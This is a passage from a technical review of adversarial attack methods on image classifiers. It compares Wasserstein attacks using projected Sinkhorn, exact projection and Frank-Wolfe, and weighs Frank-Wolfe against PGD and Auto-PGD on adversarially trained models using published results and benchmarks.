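Here 1 is a vector of ones, so Πᵀ1 lists the column sums, which make up the new image. The budget B is ε times the total brightness. All the constraints are linear, so the set of plans is convex and both PGD and Frank-Wolfe apply. The gradient's entry for Πᵢⱼ is gⱼ, the slope of the attack loss at the pixel that receives the mass.

### Why the earlier projection was inaccurate

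Wong and colleagues ran PGD on images, using a projection method they called projected Sinkhorn. The method adds an entropy term to make the projection fast, and this term favours plans that spread each pixel's mass over many destinations. The result always lies inside the threat set, but it may be far from the nearest point in the set. Moves that cancel out can use up much of the budget, as when two equally bright neighbours exchange mass.

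Wu and colleagues measured the error of projected Sinkhorn on two random 20 × 20 images that were 0.797 apart. Projecting one of them onto a ball of radius 0.5 around the other should give an image at distance 0.5. Projected Sinkhorn gave distances from 0.267 to 0.437, depending on the weight of the entropy term. With a radius of 1, the image was already inside the ball and should not have moved, but it ended up at a distance of 0.356 to 0.555. Lowering the weight of the entropy term made the projection more accurate, until the calculation failed numerically.

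This error recurs at every step of an attack and pulls the iterate back towards the original image. With small steps, the attack hardly lowered the model's accuracy.

### Exact projection

The distance limit is the only constraint that links different rows of the plan, so Wu and colleagues replace it with a penalty of λ for each unit of mass moved one unit of distance. A gradient step produces a matrix G that is no longer a valid plan. For a given λ, the method subtracts λC from G and projects each row separately onto the non-negative vectors that sum to that pixel's mass. The projection subtracts a constant from every entry in the row and sets negative results to zero.

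If the resulting plan's transport cost exceeds B, λ is too low. Otherwise, λ is too high or just right. Each bisection step halves the range of possible values. In the experiments, the initial range had a width of about 2 to 3, so 15 steps narrowed it to about 0.0001. The projection is exact up to this tolerance, but it finds the nearest plan rather than the nearest image.

### The linear step

The linear step minimizes Σ Πᵢⱼgⱼ under the same constraints, and a price λ again separates the rows. Pixel i should send its mass to whichever pixel j has the lowest gⱼ + λCᵢⱼ, which may be pixel i itself. The best λ maximizes

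−λB + Σ xᵢ minⱼ(gⱼ + λCᵢⱼ),

where xᵢ is the original brightness of pixel i.

In the three-pixel example, let g = (2, 1, −1) and B = 0.5. Moving mass from pixel 2 to pixel 3 lowers the linear approximation by 2 per unit of transport cost, and moving it from pixel 1 to pixel 3 lowers it by 1.5. The best plan therefore moves all 0.3 from pixel 2 to pixel 3, then uses the remaining 0.2 of B to move 0.1 from pixel 1 to pixel 3. The new image is (0.5, 0, 0.5), and the linear approximation falls by 0.9.

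Knowing λ is not enough to recover this plan. The best λ is 1.5, where keeping pixel 1's mass in place and sending it to pixel 3 are equally good. At a slightly higher λ, all of pixel 1's mass stays and the plan's transport cost is only 0.3. At a slightly lower λ, all of it moves and the transport cost is 1.5, three times the limit. A tiny rounding error can therefore produce an invalid adversarial example.

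Wu and colleagues solve this with a small entropy term of their own, which replaces the abrupt choice with a smooth one:

Πᵢⱼ = xᵢ · exp(−(gⱼ + λCᵢⱼ)/κ) / Σₖ exp(−(gₖ + λCᵢₖ)/κ).

The constant κ controls the amount of smoothing. With κ = 0.001, setting λ to 1.5008 makes pixel 1 send almost exactly the required sixth of its mass. Bisection finds this λ, as it does for the projection. The entropy term causes much less error here than in projected Sinkhorn because κ can be tiny without slowing the calculation.

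Smoothing may be unnecessary, because an attacker could instead average the plans from just above and just below the best λ, with weights chosen so that the result exactly meets the distance limit. In the example, weights of 5/6 and 1/6 recover the correct plan.

### Computing costs

For an image with n values, each round of bisection takes O(n² log n) time for the projection, which has to sort each row, and O(n²) for the linear step. Both steps are too slow for large images. *Wasserstein Adversarial Robustness* (Wu, 2020) reports that a full transport plan for a 224 × 224 ImageNet photograph needs about 28 GB of memory.

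All the attacks therefore use a shortcut from Wong and colleagues, which lets mass move only within a k × k neighbourhood and a single colour channel. This reduces the computational complexities to O(nk² log k) and O(nk²). With k = 5, the ImageNet plan has about 3.8 million entries instead of billions. The shortcut excludes some allowed perturbations, but every perturbation it produces stays within the Wasserstein limit.

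A round of the linear step was two to three times as fast as a round of exact projection. Both usually took 15 rounds, so the same ratio should hold for the whole subproblem. The timings exclude computing the network's gradient, so the speedup for a complete Frank-Wolfe attack would be smaller. Projected Sinkhorn took 33 to 116 rounds in the main experiments, and each round took five to seven times as long as a round of exact projection on MNIST and CIFAR-10, and about twice as long on ImageNet.

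### Accuracy under attack

The table shows the accuracy of undefended models under the three attacks. For projected Sinkhorn, it gives the best result among the entropy settings that did not fail numerically. The ImageNet figures come from only 100 photographs, 72 of which the model classified correctly before the attack.

| Dataset and ε | PGD, projected Sinkhorn | PGD, exact projection | Frank-Wolfe |
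|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1 | 95.2% | 63.4% | 67.5% |
| MNIST, 0.2 | 82.3% | 13.3% | 16.9% |
| MNIST, 0.5 | 40.1% | 0.0% | 0.1% |
| CIFAR-10, 0.001 | 89.9% | 30.3% | 33.5% |
| CIFAR-10, 0.005 | 65.6% | 3.4% | 3.7% |
| ImageNet, 0.001 | 61.2% | 9.0% | 10.0% |
| ImageNet, 0.005 | 38.1% | 7.0% | 7.0% |

Frank-Wolfe and exact PGD differ by at most about four points, and by almost nothing at larger radii, where both attacks fool the model on almost every image. The older attack is tens of points behind in every row. Wong and colleagues needed ε = 0.1 to reduce a CIFAR-10 model's accuracy to 3%, which is 20 times the radius at which the new attacks had about the same effect.

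Wu and colleagues suggest that PGD's small lead comes from its projection, which has no smoothing error, and its step size, which was tuned for each dataset while Frank-Wolfe always used the standard schedule. Exact PGD converged slightly faster with the best of four step sizes, but a poor choice made it slow or erratic. An attacker without time for tuning might therefore do better with Frank-Wolfe.

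Frank-Wolfe also used less of the allowed distance. On 100 MNIST images with ε = 0.5, before any pixel values were corrected, its perturbations had an average Wasserstein distance of 0.428, compared with 0.493 for exact PGD. Averaging may explain this. If one step moves mass from pixel A to pixel B and a later step moves it back, both moves in the averaged plan count toward the distance limit even though they partly cancel in the image.

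### Projection accuracy and step direction

Exact PGD differed from the older attack in both its projection and its gradient steps. The older attack used only the gradient's signs, whereas exact PGD kept its relative magnitudes. The clearest evidence for the effect of projection accuracy comes from changing only the entropy weight in projected Sinkhorn. On CIFAR-10 at ε = 0.005, reducing this weight from 1/3,000 to 1/10,000 lowered the model's accuracy from 85.7% to 65.6%.

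Hu, Salman and colleagues (2020), in *Improved Image Wasserstein Attacks and Defenses*, showed that better steps also strengthen the attack. They kept an approximate Sinkhorn projection but made the steps larger and replaced the signed gradient with the ordinary one. On an MNIST model that Wong and colleagues had adversarially trained, at a radius of about 0.26, accuracy was 91% under the original attack, 69% with larger steps, and 8% with both larger steps and the ordinary gradient.

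Accurate projection probably strengthens attacks much further. Hu and colleagues' best attack left the MNIST model with 39% accuracy at a radius of about 0.13, while exact PGD left a model from the same source with 1.1% at 0.1. The two papers may have counted accuracy differently, since Hu and colleagues list 100% at small radii for a model that makes some errors on clean images, but this alone is unlikely to explain such a large gap.

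The entropy term also affects how the perturbations look. Wong and colleagues noticed that their perturbations followed the shapes in the image and considered this typical of Wasserstein attacks. Wu and colleagues found that accurate attacks moved the mass of only a few pixels, and that the shapes reappeared when they increased the smoothing in the linear step. Strong smoothing spreads every pixel's mass evenly, which changes little in flat regions but blurs the edges.

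### Keeping pixels in range

Moving mass between pixels can make a pixel brighter than white. In one batch of MNIST images, where the maximum valid pixel value is 1, Frank-Wolfe produced values as high as 4.0 and exact PGD as high as 4.1. Clipping pixels to the valid range is harmless for Lp balls, but here it removes mass, and the Wasserstein distance is defined only between images with equal mass. Hu and colleagues found that images clipped by a strong attack exceeded the Wasserstein limit by 50% on average.

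Wu and colleagues correct the final plan with another projection, which also requires every column to add up to at most 1. This projection needs a separate multiplier for each pixel as well as λ, so it is much slower, and they run it only once. The correction weakens the attacks. On MNIST at ε = 0.1, it raised the model's accuracy from 42.6% to 63.4% under exact PGD and from 48.3% to 67.5% under Frank-Wolfe. The results table above includes this correction for the two new attacks but not for projected Sinkhorn, so the older attack's true performance may be even worse. Hu and colleagues instead include the pixel limit in every Sinkhorn projection, so their attack needs no final correction.

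### Adversarially trained models

Wu and colleagues also used Frank-Wolfe for adversarial training and compared the resulting models with those Wong and colleagues had trained using projected Sinkhorn. The table shows accuracy at ε = 0.5 for MNIST and 0.005 for CIFAR-10.

| Dataset and training attack | Clean | PGD, projected Sinkhorn | PGD, exact projection | Frank-Wolfe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, Frank-Wolfe | 95.83% | 86.8% | 59.7% | 66.8% |
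| MNIST, projected Sinkhorn | 97.28% | 86.5% | 0.6% | 39.6% |
| CIFAR-10, Frank-Wolfe | 82.57% | 80.1% | 56.8% | 62.6% |
| CIFAR-10, projected Sinkhorn | 81.68% | 81.0% | 42.2% | 41.2% |

Training with the stronger attack made a large difference. The MNIST model trained with projected Sinkhorn was robust to little except that attack. At ε = 0.1, exact PGD reduced its accuracy to 1.1% and the undefended model's to 63.4%.

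The 39.6% accuracy under Frank-Wolfe on that model is an artefact of the pixel correction. Before the correction, Frank-Wolfe fooled the model on every image. After it, accuracy rose with the radius, from 4.8% at ε = 0.1 to 39.6% at ε = 0.5. True robust accuracy cannot rise with the radius, because a larger threat set contains every perturbation in a smaller one.

On CIFAR-10, exact PGD was 5.8 points stronger than Frank-Wolfe against the model trained with Frank-Wolfe, but one point weaker against the model trained with projected Sinkhorn. Frank-Wolfe was slightly stronger against the Sinkhorn-trained model at all five radii, and its lead at ε = 0.005 was 3.1 points before the pixel correction. The Frank-Wolfe-trained model may have partly overfitted to its training attack, which would make Frank-Wolfe look weaker than it is. Running both attacks on a model trained with exact PGD would help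 test this explanation.

### Later comparisons

*Can perceptual similarity metrics be used to compare adversarial attacks?* (Bezirganyan, 2023) compares Wu and colleagues' Frank-Wolfe attack with Hu and colleagues' version of PGD on Imagenette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet. With default settings and the same nominal ε, Frank-Wolfe made the network misclassify more images but took an average of 902 seconds per batch, compared with 329 for PGD. Frank-Wolfe's faster linear step therefore does not guarantee a faster attack.

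Part of the difference in strength may come from the definition of ε. Hu and colleagues scale each colour channel to a total mass of 1 and add up the three channels' distances, while Wu and colleagues divide the total cost by the mass of the whole image. If the code follows these definitions, the same ε allows Hu and colleagues' PGD attack only about a third as much movement on a typical colour image. Bezirganyan also chose radii at which each attack fooled the network about 99% of the time: 0.0335 for Frank-Wolfe and 0.321 for PGD. Adjusting for the definitions would reduce this tenfold difference to about threefold, still in Frank-Wolfe's favour.

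That experiment did not include exact-projection PGD, and neither did *A Framework for Verification of Wasserstein Adversarial Robustness* (2021). The 2021 paper describes perturbations as flows of mass and projects the flows instead of the images. Its PGD attack was about 160 times as fast as Wong and colleagues' but needed perturbations about 1.2 times as large. Korotkova and Katrutsa tested Frank-Wolfe only under L1, L2 and L∞ limits. Some newer work, such as *Wasserstein distributional robustness of neural networks* (2023), uses the Wasserstein distance to set one limit on how far the attacker can shift a whole dataset, instead of a separate limit on moving mass within each image.

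## Frank-Wolfe against PGD on robust models

No published experiment appears to have run Frank-Wolfe and a comparable PGD attack on the same adversarially trained models under the usual L∞ or L2 limits and reported how many errors each found. The Wasserstein experiments did this for a less common threat set, and neither attack was stronger on every model. The evidence for L∞ and L2 comes from theory, experiments that come close to this comparison, and the amount of computation each attack needs. It suggests that any difference is small, at least for L∞.

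### What a fair comparison needs

Someone who says that Frank-Wolfe beats PGD on robust models could mean several things, and each needs its own measurement.

| Claim | What to measure |
|---|---|
| Frank-Wolfe lowers robust accuracy further | robust accuracy under each attack |
| Frank-Wolfe breaks inputs that PGD misses | inputs that only Frank-Wolfe breaks, compared with the new inputs that another PGD run breaks |
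| Frank-Wolfe finds the same errors sooner | the number of gradients and the time until each input first fails |

A fair comparison of Frank-Wolfe and PGD requires the same models, threat set, loss and number of gradient evaluations for both attacks, and equally careful tuning. Differences in any of these can easily affect the results more than the difference between the search rules.

Habibi and colleagues ran PGD on a randomized CIFAR-10 model that resists attacks without adversarial training. Its accuracy under attack fell from 79.80% with 10 steps to 76.10% with 100. On such a model, a 10-step Frank-Wolfe attack could look almost four points weaker than a 100-step PGD attack even if the two methods were equally effective at the same number of steps.

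The loss can matter as much. *Wavelet Regularization Benefits Adversarial Training* (2022) reports two Auto-PGD attacks on an adversarially trained CIFAR-100 network. Accuracy was 28.90% with cross-entropy and 25.77% with a targeted loss that doesn't depend on the scale of the model's scores. Trying several wrong labels may also have helped the targeted attack.

In *Understanding Sensitivity of Differential Attention through the Lens of Adversarial Robustness* (Takahashi, Yamabe and colleagues, 2025), rerunning PGD from three random starting points per input also raised its success rate on all four datasets in this test. Restarts may help Frank-Wolfe less, because with the standard step sizes the starting point affects only the first gradient. If the gradient's signs barely change within the threat set, every restart will follow nearly the same path.

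Chance can produce small differences in robust accuracy between the two attacks. Suppose that among 10,000 images, about 50 fail only under Frank-Wolfe and about 50 only under PGD. Chance alone would typically make these counts differ by about 10, so a gap of 0.1 points in robust accuracy would not show that either attack is stronger, while a gap of 0.3 points would be hard to dismiss.

Frank-Wolfe and PGD could break different images even if the robust accuracies are equal. But if Frank-Wolfe breaks 30 images that PGD misses, the difference may come only from PGD's random starting points. The right control is a second PGD run with new random starts and as many gradient evaluations as the Frank-Wolfe run. If that run also breaks about 30 images that the first PGD run missed, switching to Frank-Wolfe gives an attacker no advantage over rerunning PGD.

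Running more PGD is a strong alternative to Frank-Wolfe for the same amount of computation. In *Adversarial Frontiers*, Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026) built ensembles by repeatedly adding whichever attack run improved the results most per network pass. Their largest L∞ ensemble uses up to 12,000 forward and backward passes per image, 8,700 of them for random restarts, mostly of a version of Auto-PGD.

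The best way to measure an attack's speed is to record the step at which each input first fails. Speed on these inputs matters less when testing robust models, because most of the computation goes to inputs that never fail. Suppose half of the images resist a 100-step attack and the other half fail after five steps on average. The attack then needs an average of 52.5 gradients per image. An attack that broke the weak images twice as fast would need 51.25, only 2.4% fewer. To save much more, the evaluator would have to stop earlier on the images that resist.

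AttackBench, a benchmark described in *Evaluating the Evaluators* (2025), already follows many of these rules. It runs attacks on the same models with a fixed limit on forward and backward passes, and compares each attack with the best result any of them found.

### Why the results should be similar

Frank-Wolfe and PGD come to rest at the same points. Euclidean PGD stays at x if the nearest point of the threat set to x − α∇f(x) is x itself. In a convex set, this is true exactly when the step −α∇f(x) makes an angle of at least 90 degrees with every direction that leads from x to another allowed point v. In symbols,

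⟨∇f(x), v − x⟩ ≥ 0 for every v in the threat set.

This is also the condition for a Frank-Wolfe gap of zero. Signed PGD has the same fixed points on the L∞ ball, because a step followed by clipping leaves a coordinate unchanged only if its partial derivative is zero or it is already at its bound in the descent direction.

Although the attacks share the same resting points, they may reach different ones, or none within 20 steps. A second argument applies to robust models in particular. If the gradient's signs never changed, both attacks would end at the same corner of the L∞ ball. Frank-Wolfe with a first step size of 1 would get there in one step, while signed PGD with steps of ε/4 would need four from the original image and at most eight from a random start.

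Tsiligkaridis and Roberts (2021), in *Understanding Frank-Wolfe Adversarial Training*, found near-maximal distortion ratios on robust models for both PGD and Frank-Wolfe, so both perturbations end near a corner of the L∞ ball. On ordinary models, they seem to end farther from a corner.

They need not be near the same corner, though, since a CIFAR-10 threat set has 2³⁰⁷² of them. Mądry and colleagues' PGD runs ended far apart but with similar losses. If many corners give almost equally high losses, it makes little difference to an attacker which one the attack finds.

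### One pixel on two paths

The attacks can still differ when the sign of the gradient at a pixel changes during the attack. Suppose the best perturbation at one pixel is ε, but the gradient there has the wrong sign for the first five steps and the right sign after that. The table shows the pixel's perturbation as a fraction of ε, starting from zero, under Frank-Wolfe with γ = 2/(k + 2), where k counts from zero, and under signed PGD with steps of ε/4.

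| Steps taken | Frank-Wolfe | Signed PGD |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | −1.00 | −1.00 |
| 6 | −0.43 | −0.75 |
| 8 | 0.17 | −0.25 |
| 10 | 0.45 | 0.25 |
| 11 | 0.55 | 0.50 |
| 12 | 0.62 | 0.75 |
| 13 | 0.67 | 1.00 |
| 20 | 0.86 | 1.00 |

Frank-Wolfe recovers faster at first. Its sixth step, of size 2/7, moves the pixel 2/7 of the way from −ε to ε, a distance of 0.57ε, while PGD can move it only 0.25ε. Later Frank-Wolfe slows down, because its step size keeps shrinking and the early wrong steps keep some of their weight. After 13 steps, the five wrong ones still have 16% of the weight. PGD does not average over its past steps in this way, and it reaches the limit after eight right steps.

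Which attack looks stronger therefore depends on the number of steps, with Frank-Wolfe ahead after 10 and behind after 13. It also depends on PGD's step size. With steps of ε/2, PGD would bring the pixel back to ε after nine steps in total, when Frank-Wolfe has it at 0.33ε. A comparison that uses one number of steps and one PGD step size could favour either method.

The effect on the loss is limited if few pixels behave like this. To first order, a pixel that stops short of its limit reduces the loss the attacker reaches by its slope times the missing distance. Pixels whose slope frequently changes sign tend to have slopes near zero, so for many of them the reduction is very small.

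### Auto-PGD's resemblance to Frank-Wolfe

Ordinary PGD with a fixed step is no longer the strongest version to compare against. Croce and Hein's Auto-PGD has momentum and shrinking steps, which are also the main features of Chen and colleagues' attack with a decreasing step size. On the L∞ ball, it first takes a signed step of length αₜ from the current perturbation:

zₜ = clip(δₜ − αₜ·sign(∇f(xₜ))).

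It then moves three-quarters of the way to zₜ and adds a quarter of its previous move:

δₜ₊₁ = clip(δₜ + 0.75(zₜ − δₜ) + 0.25(δₜ − δₜ₋₁)).

The very first update is an exception and goes all the way to zₜ.

The step length αₜ starts at 2ε, the full width of the cube. A signed step this long takes every coordinate to its limit or beyond from anywhere in the cube, so clipping always produces the corner that the linear minimization step would return. Without the momentum term, the second formula would then be a Frank-Wolfe update with γ = 0.75, so Auto-PGD begins as a Frank-Wolfe attack with an unusual kind of momentum.

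On the L2 ball, the match is only approximate. A step of 2ε along the normalized gradient, followed by projection, can point up to 30 degrees away from the Frank-Wolfe direction.

Auto-PGD differs from Frank-Wolfe in how it shortens its steps. At set checkpoints, if too few recent steps improved the loss, it halves αₜ and returns to the best point found so far. In a 100-step attack, the first checkpoint comes after 22 steps. Frank-Wolfe with the standard schedule shortens its steps whether or not the attack is making progress, and it has no rule for returning to a better point.

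In the one-pixel example, a long Auto-PGD attack starting from zero would also reach −ε during the five wrong steps. The first right step would take the pixel to 0.5ε and the second to ε. This is faster than either attack in the table, although such large moves could overshoot if the loss curves sharply.

If Frank-Wolfe's long early steps and shorter later ones helped against robust models, Auto-PGD should already get most of that benefit. In Croce and Hein's tests with cross-entropy, Auto-PGD's average gain over the version of ordinary PGD that most often did best was less than one point. That is a reasonable guess at how much the step sizes would help Frank-Wolfe, but testing it requires running Frank-Wolfe on the same models.

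### Tests on adversarially trained models

Tsiligkaridis and Roberts ran 20-step Frank-Wolfe and PGD attacks on the same robust CIFAR-10 models to measure distortion ratios, but they did not report how many images each attack made the models misclassify. Their accuracy tests used PGD and black-box attacks.

Their training results are indirect evidence. On CIFAR-10, networks trained against Frank-Wolfe and against PGD both kept about 47.2% accuracy under 100-step PGD. On SVHN, a dataset of photographed house numbers, the two training methods gave these results:

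| Training attack | Clean accuracy | Accuracy in four attack tests |
|---|---|---|
| 10-step Frank-Wolfe | 94.23% | 57.36%, 79.28%, 54.42%, 75.29% |
| 10-step PGD | 94.41% | 54.46%, 77.33%, 53.03%, 73.69% |

The Frank-Wolfe network was more robust in every test, by 1.4 to 2.9 points. If Frank-Wolfe were a much weaker attack on models in training, one would expect this network to be less robust.

However, a network's robustness is only a rough measure of the strength of the attack used to train it. In Tsiligkaridis and Roberts's later experiments with ε = 8/255, training with two PGD steps gave almost as much robustness under AutoAttack as training with ten, although two steps were clearly worse at 16/255. Frank-Wolfe could therefore be somewhat weaker or stronger than PGD without much effect on the trained network.

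The papers that compare Frank-Wolfe and PGD as attacks mostly use undefended models. Chen and colleagues used them in their main tests, and Korotkova and Katrutsa used them in all of theirs. Korotkova and Katrutsa mention L1, L2 and L∞ limits in their list of contributions, but their tables give Frank-Wolfe and PGD results only for L1. They acknowledge that other norms generally give more effective attacks.

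Public leaderboards do not compare Frank-Wolfe with PGD either. RobustBench lists 98 CIFAR-10 models under L∞ and 20 under L2, as well as 38 CIFAR-100 and 30 ImageNet models, according to Bunzel, but their robustness scores all come from AutoAttack. Recent evaluations also left out Frank-Wolfe. Scionis and colleagues tested 30 robust models with seven other attack algorithms, and Habibi and colleagues used PGD, AutoAttack, Square Attack and attacks transferred from another model.

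### How much AutoAttack might miss

The attacks in AutoAttack differ in their losses and search methods. A Frank-Wolfe attack with cross-entropy would use a loss that AutoAttack already includes and a search rule that starts out much like Auto-PGD's. This makes it an unpromising addition, but its absence from AutoAttack is not evidence that it would fail.

Scionis and colleagues' results give an idea of how much attacks could still improve on AutoAttack. For each image, they recorded the smallest perturbation that any attack in their pool found. They plotted the share of images the model still classifies correctly against ε, once for these best results and once for AutoAttack. Their score compares how far the two curves fall below the model's clean accuracy. It is 100% if AutoAttack matches the best results at every ε.

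AutoAttack scored between 98.3% and 99.9% under L∞ on the 30 models, and between 93.7% and almost 100% under L2. Scionis and colleagues ran it at only ten values of ε per model and joined the points with straight lines, so these scores may be slightly too low. The L2 scores were lowest on ImageNet models trained for L∞ robustness. If a new attack can find many more errors than AutoAttack, it is more likely to do so on these models under L2 than in the standard L∞ test.

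These scores are relative to the pool, so they don't rule out errors that every attack in it missed. Adding Frank-Wolfe to the pool would directly test whether it finds such errors. If the best results did not improve, or improved no more than they would with another Auto-PGD restart, Frank-Wolfe would add little on these models.

A test that needs less compute would run Frank-Wolfe only on the images that AutoAttack fails to break. If there are 5,000 such images and Frank-Wolfe breaks none of them, the share of such images it can break is probably below 0.06%. Any image it does break is an error that AutoAttack missed, though the second PGD run is still needed as a control.

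Any improvement would have to be larger than the effect of small changes to the evaluation. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) used AutoAttack without FAB and with 40 steps instead of 100, which gave accuracies about 0.5% higher than those on the RobustBench leaderboard. A Frank-Wolfe attack that beat this reduced version by half a point might only match the full one.

AutoAttack can miss many adversarial examples on unusual models. Habibi and colleagues' randomized model had 76.63% accuracy under the version of AutoAttack for randomized models, but only 70.59% under PGD examples made on a separate ResNet-50. The extra errors came from using another network's gradients. Frank-Wolfe would use the same gradients as the attacks in AutoAttack, so this result does not suggest that Frank-Wolfe would find those errors.

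### PGD paths and measured robustness

*Geometry Is Not Robustness* (Durgule, 2026) studies only PGD, but it gives some idea of how much an attack's path matters. Durgule recorded every step of 20-step PGD attacks on three small networks for Fashion-MNIST, a dataset of clothing images. One network had ordinary training, and the other two had adversarial training with ε = 0.1 and ε = 0.2. For each network, Durgule attacked 3,000 correctly classified images, using one random start and steps of ε/4, as in the one-pixel example.

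The table compares the two robust networks. The first row gives the average cosine similarity between successive gradients at the start of the attack, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated directions. The accuracies come from separate PGD attacks with three restarts.

| Measurement | Trained with ε = 0.1 | Trained with ε = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient similarity, attack with ε = 0.1 | 0.758 | 0.198 |
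| Robust accuracy at ε = 0.1 | 72.98% | 75.26% |
| Robust accuracy at ε = 0.2 | 8.35% | 68.24% |

The low similarity of 0.198 weakens the argument that gradient signs change little on robust models. If gradient entries roughly follow a normal distribution, this similarity means that the sign changes in about 44% of pixels after a single short step, compared with 23% for a similarity of 0.758. Frank-Wolfe and PGD could take very different paths on such a network. The result shows that adversarial training does not always make gradients consistent, but it comes from one small network on a simple dataset, whereas Tsiligkaridis and Roberts found high distortion ratios on three CIFAR-10 architectures.

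Despite their very different gradient behaviour, the two networks' accuracies were only 2.3 points apart at ε = 0.1. Their average final losses were also close, at 0.388 and 0.440. Durgule stresses that these similar losses went with accuracies of 8.35% and 68.24%, and concludes that loss curves are a poor guide to robustness. But those accuracies are for ε = 0.2, while the losses come from attacks with ε = 0.1, where the accuracies are also similar.

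The study varied the model but not the attack, so it can't show the effect of changing the attack. Its method would suit that experiment well. Recording the loss and predicted label at every step of Frank-Wolfe and PGD on one robust network would show whether their paths separate, whether they reach similar losses, and which attack causes each image to be misclassified in fewer steps.

Durgule found that the last of these measurements separated the networks most clearly. The ordinary network usually failed at the first step. The network trained with ε = 0.1 failed at many different steps, and the network trained with ε = 0.2 withstood the whole attack on many images. A faster attack would have the most effect on networks like the second, which fail on many images but not immediately.

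### Counting network passes

For L∞ and L2 constraints, projection is so fast that a Frank-Wolfe step and a PGD step take about the same time. Each needs one forward pass through the network to compute the loss and one backward pass to compute the gradient.

A 20-step attack of either kind therefore needs 40 passes, plus one to check the final label. Momentum does not change this. Choosing the Frank-Wolfe step size by testing the loss at one trial point per step raises the total to 60, so with a budget of 40 passes, the attack could take only 13 steps. An adaptive step size has to make each step about 50% more effective to pay for itself. (Backward passes usually take longer than forward passes, so the true cost of the trial points is somewhat lower.)

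Frank-Wolfe may still need fewer steps than PGD. It did in Chen and colleagues' ImageNet test, but that test used an undefended model and poorly matched step sizes. On a robust model with stable gradient signs, Frank-Wolfe's full first step saves time compared with PGD in steps of ε/4. Auto-PGD and FGSM also reach a corner of the L∞ ball in one step, so this advantage comes from the step length and does not require Frank-Wolfe.

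Frank-Wolfe has a stronger convergence guarantee on the L2 ball than on the L∞ ball. Tsiligkaridis and Roberts cite a result by Rector-Brooks and colleagues for smooth losses on strongly convex sets such as the L2 ball, whose boundaries curve everywhere. On these sets, the bound on the Frank-Wolfe gap after T steps shrinks in proportion to 1/T instead of 1/√T, so halving the bound takes twice as many steps instead of four times as many. Like the other convergence guarantees, this one matters little for attacks that stop at the first misclassified input.

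Averaging also has a drawback on the L2 ball, because it can leave the perturbation shorter than ε. If the first two gradients are 60 degrees apart, two Frank-Wolfe steps with the standard schedule produce a perturbation of length only 0.88ε. PGD with long enough steps would end on the boundary and use all of ε. An attacker could rescale the final Frank-Wolfe perturbation to length ε with almost no extra computation, and a fair L2 comparison should probably include that version too.
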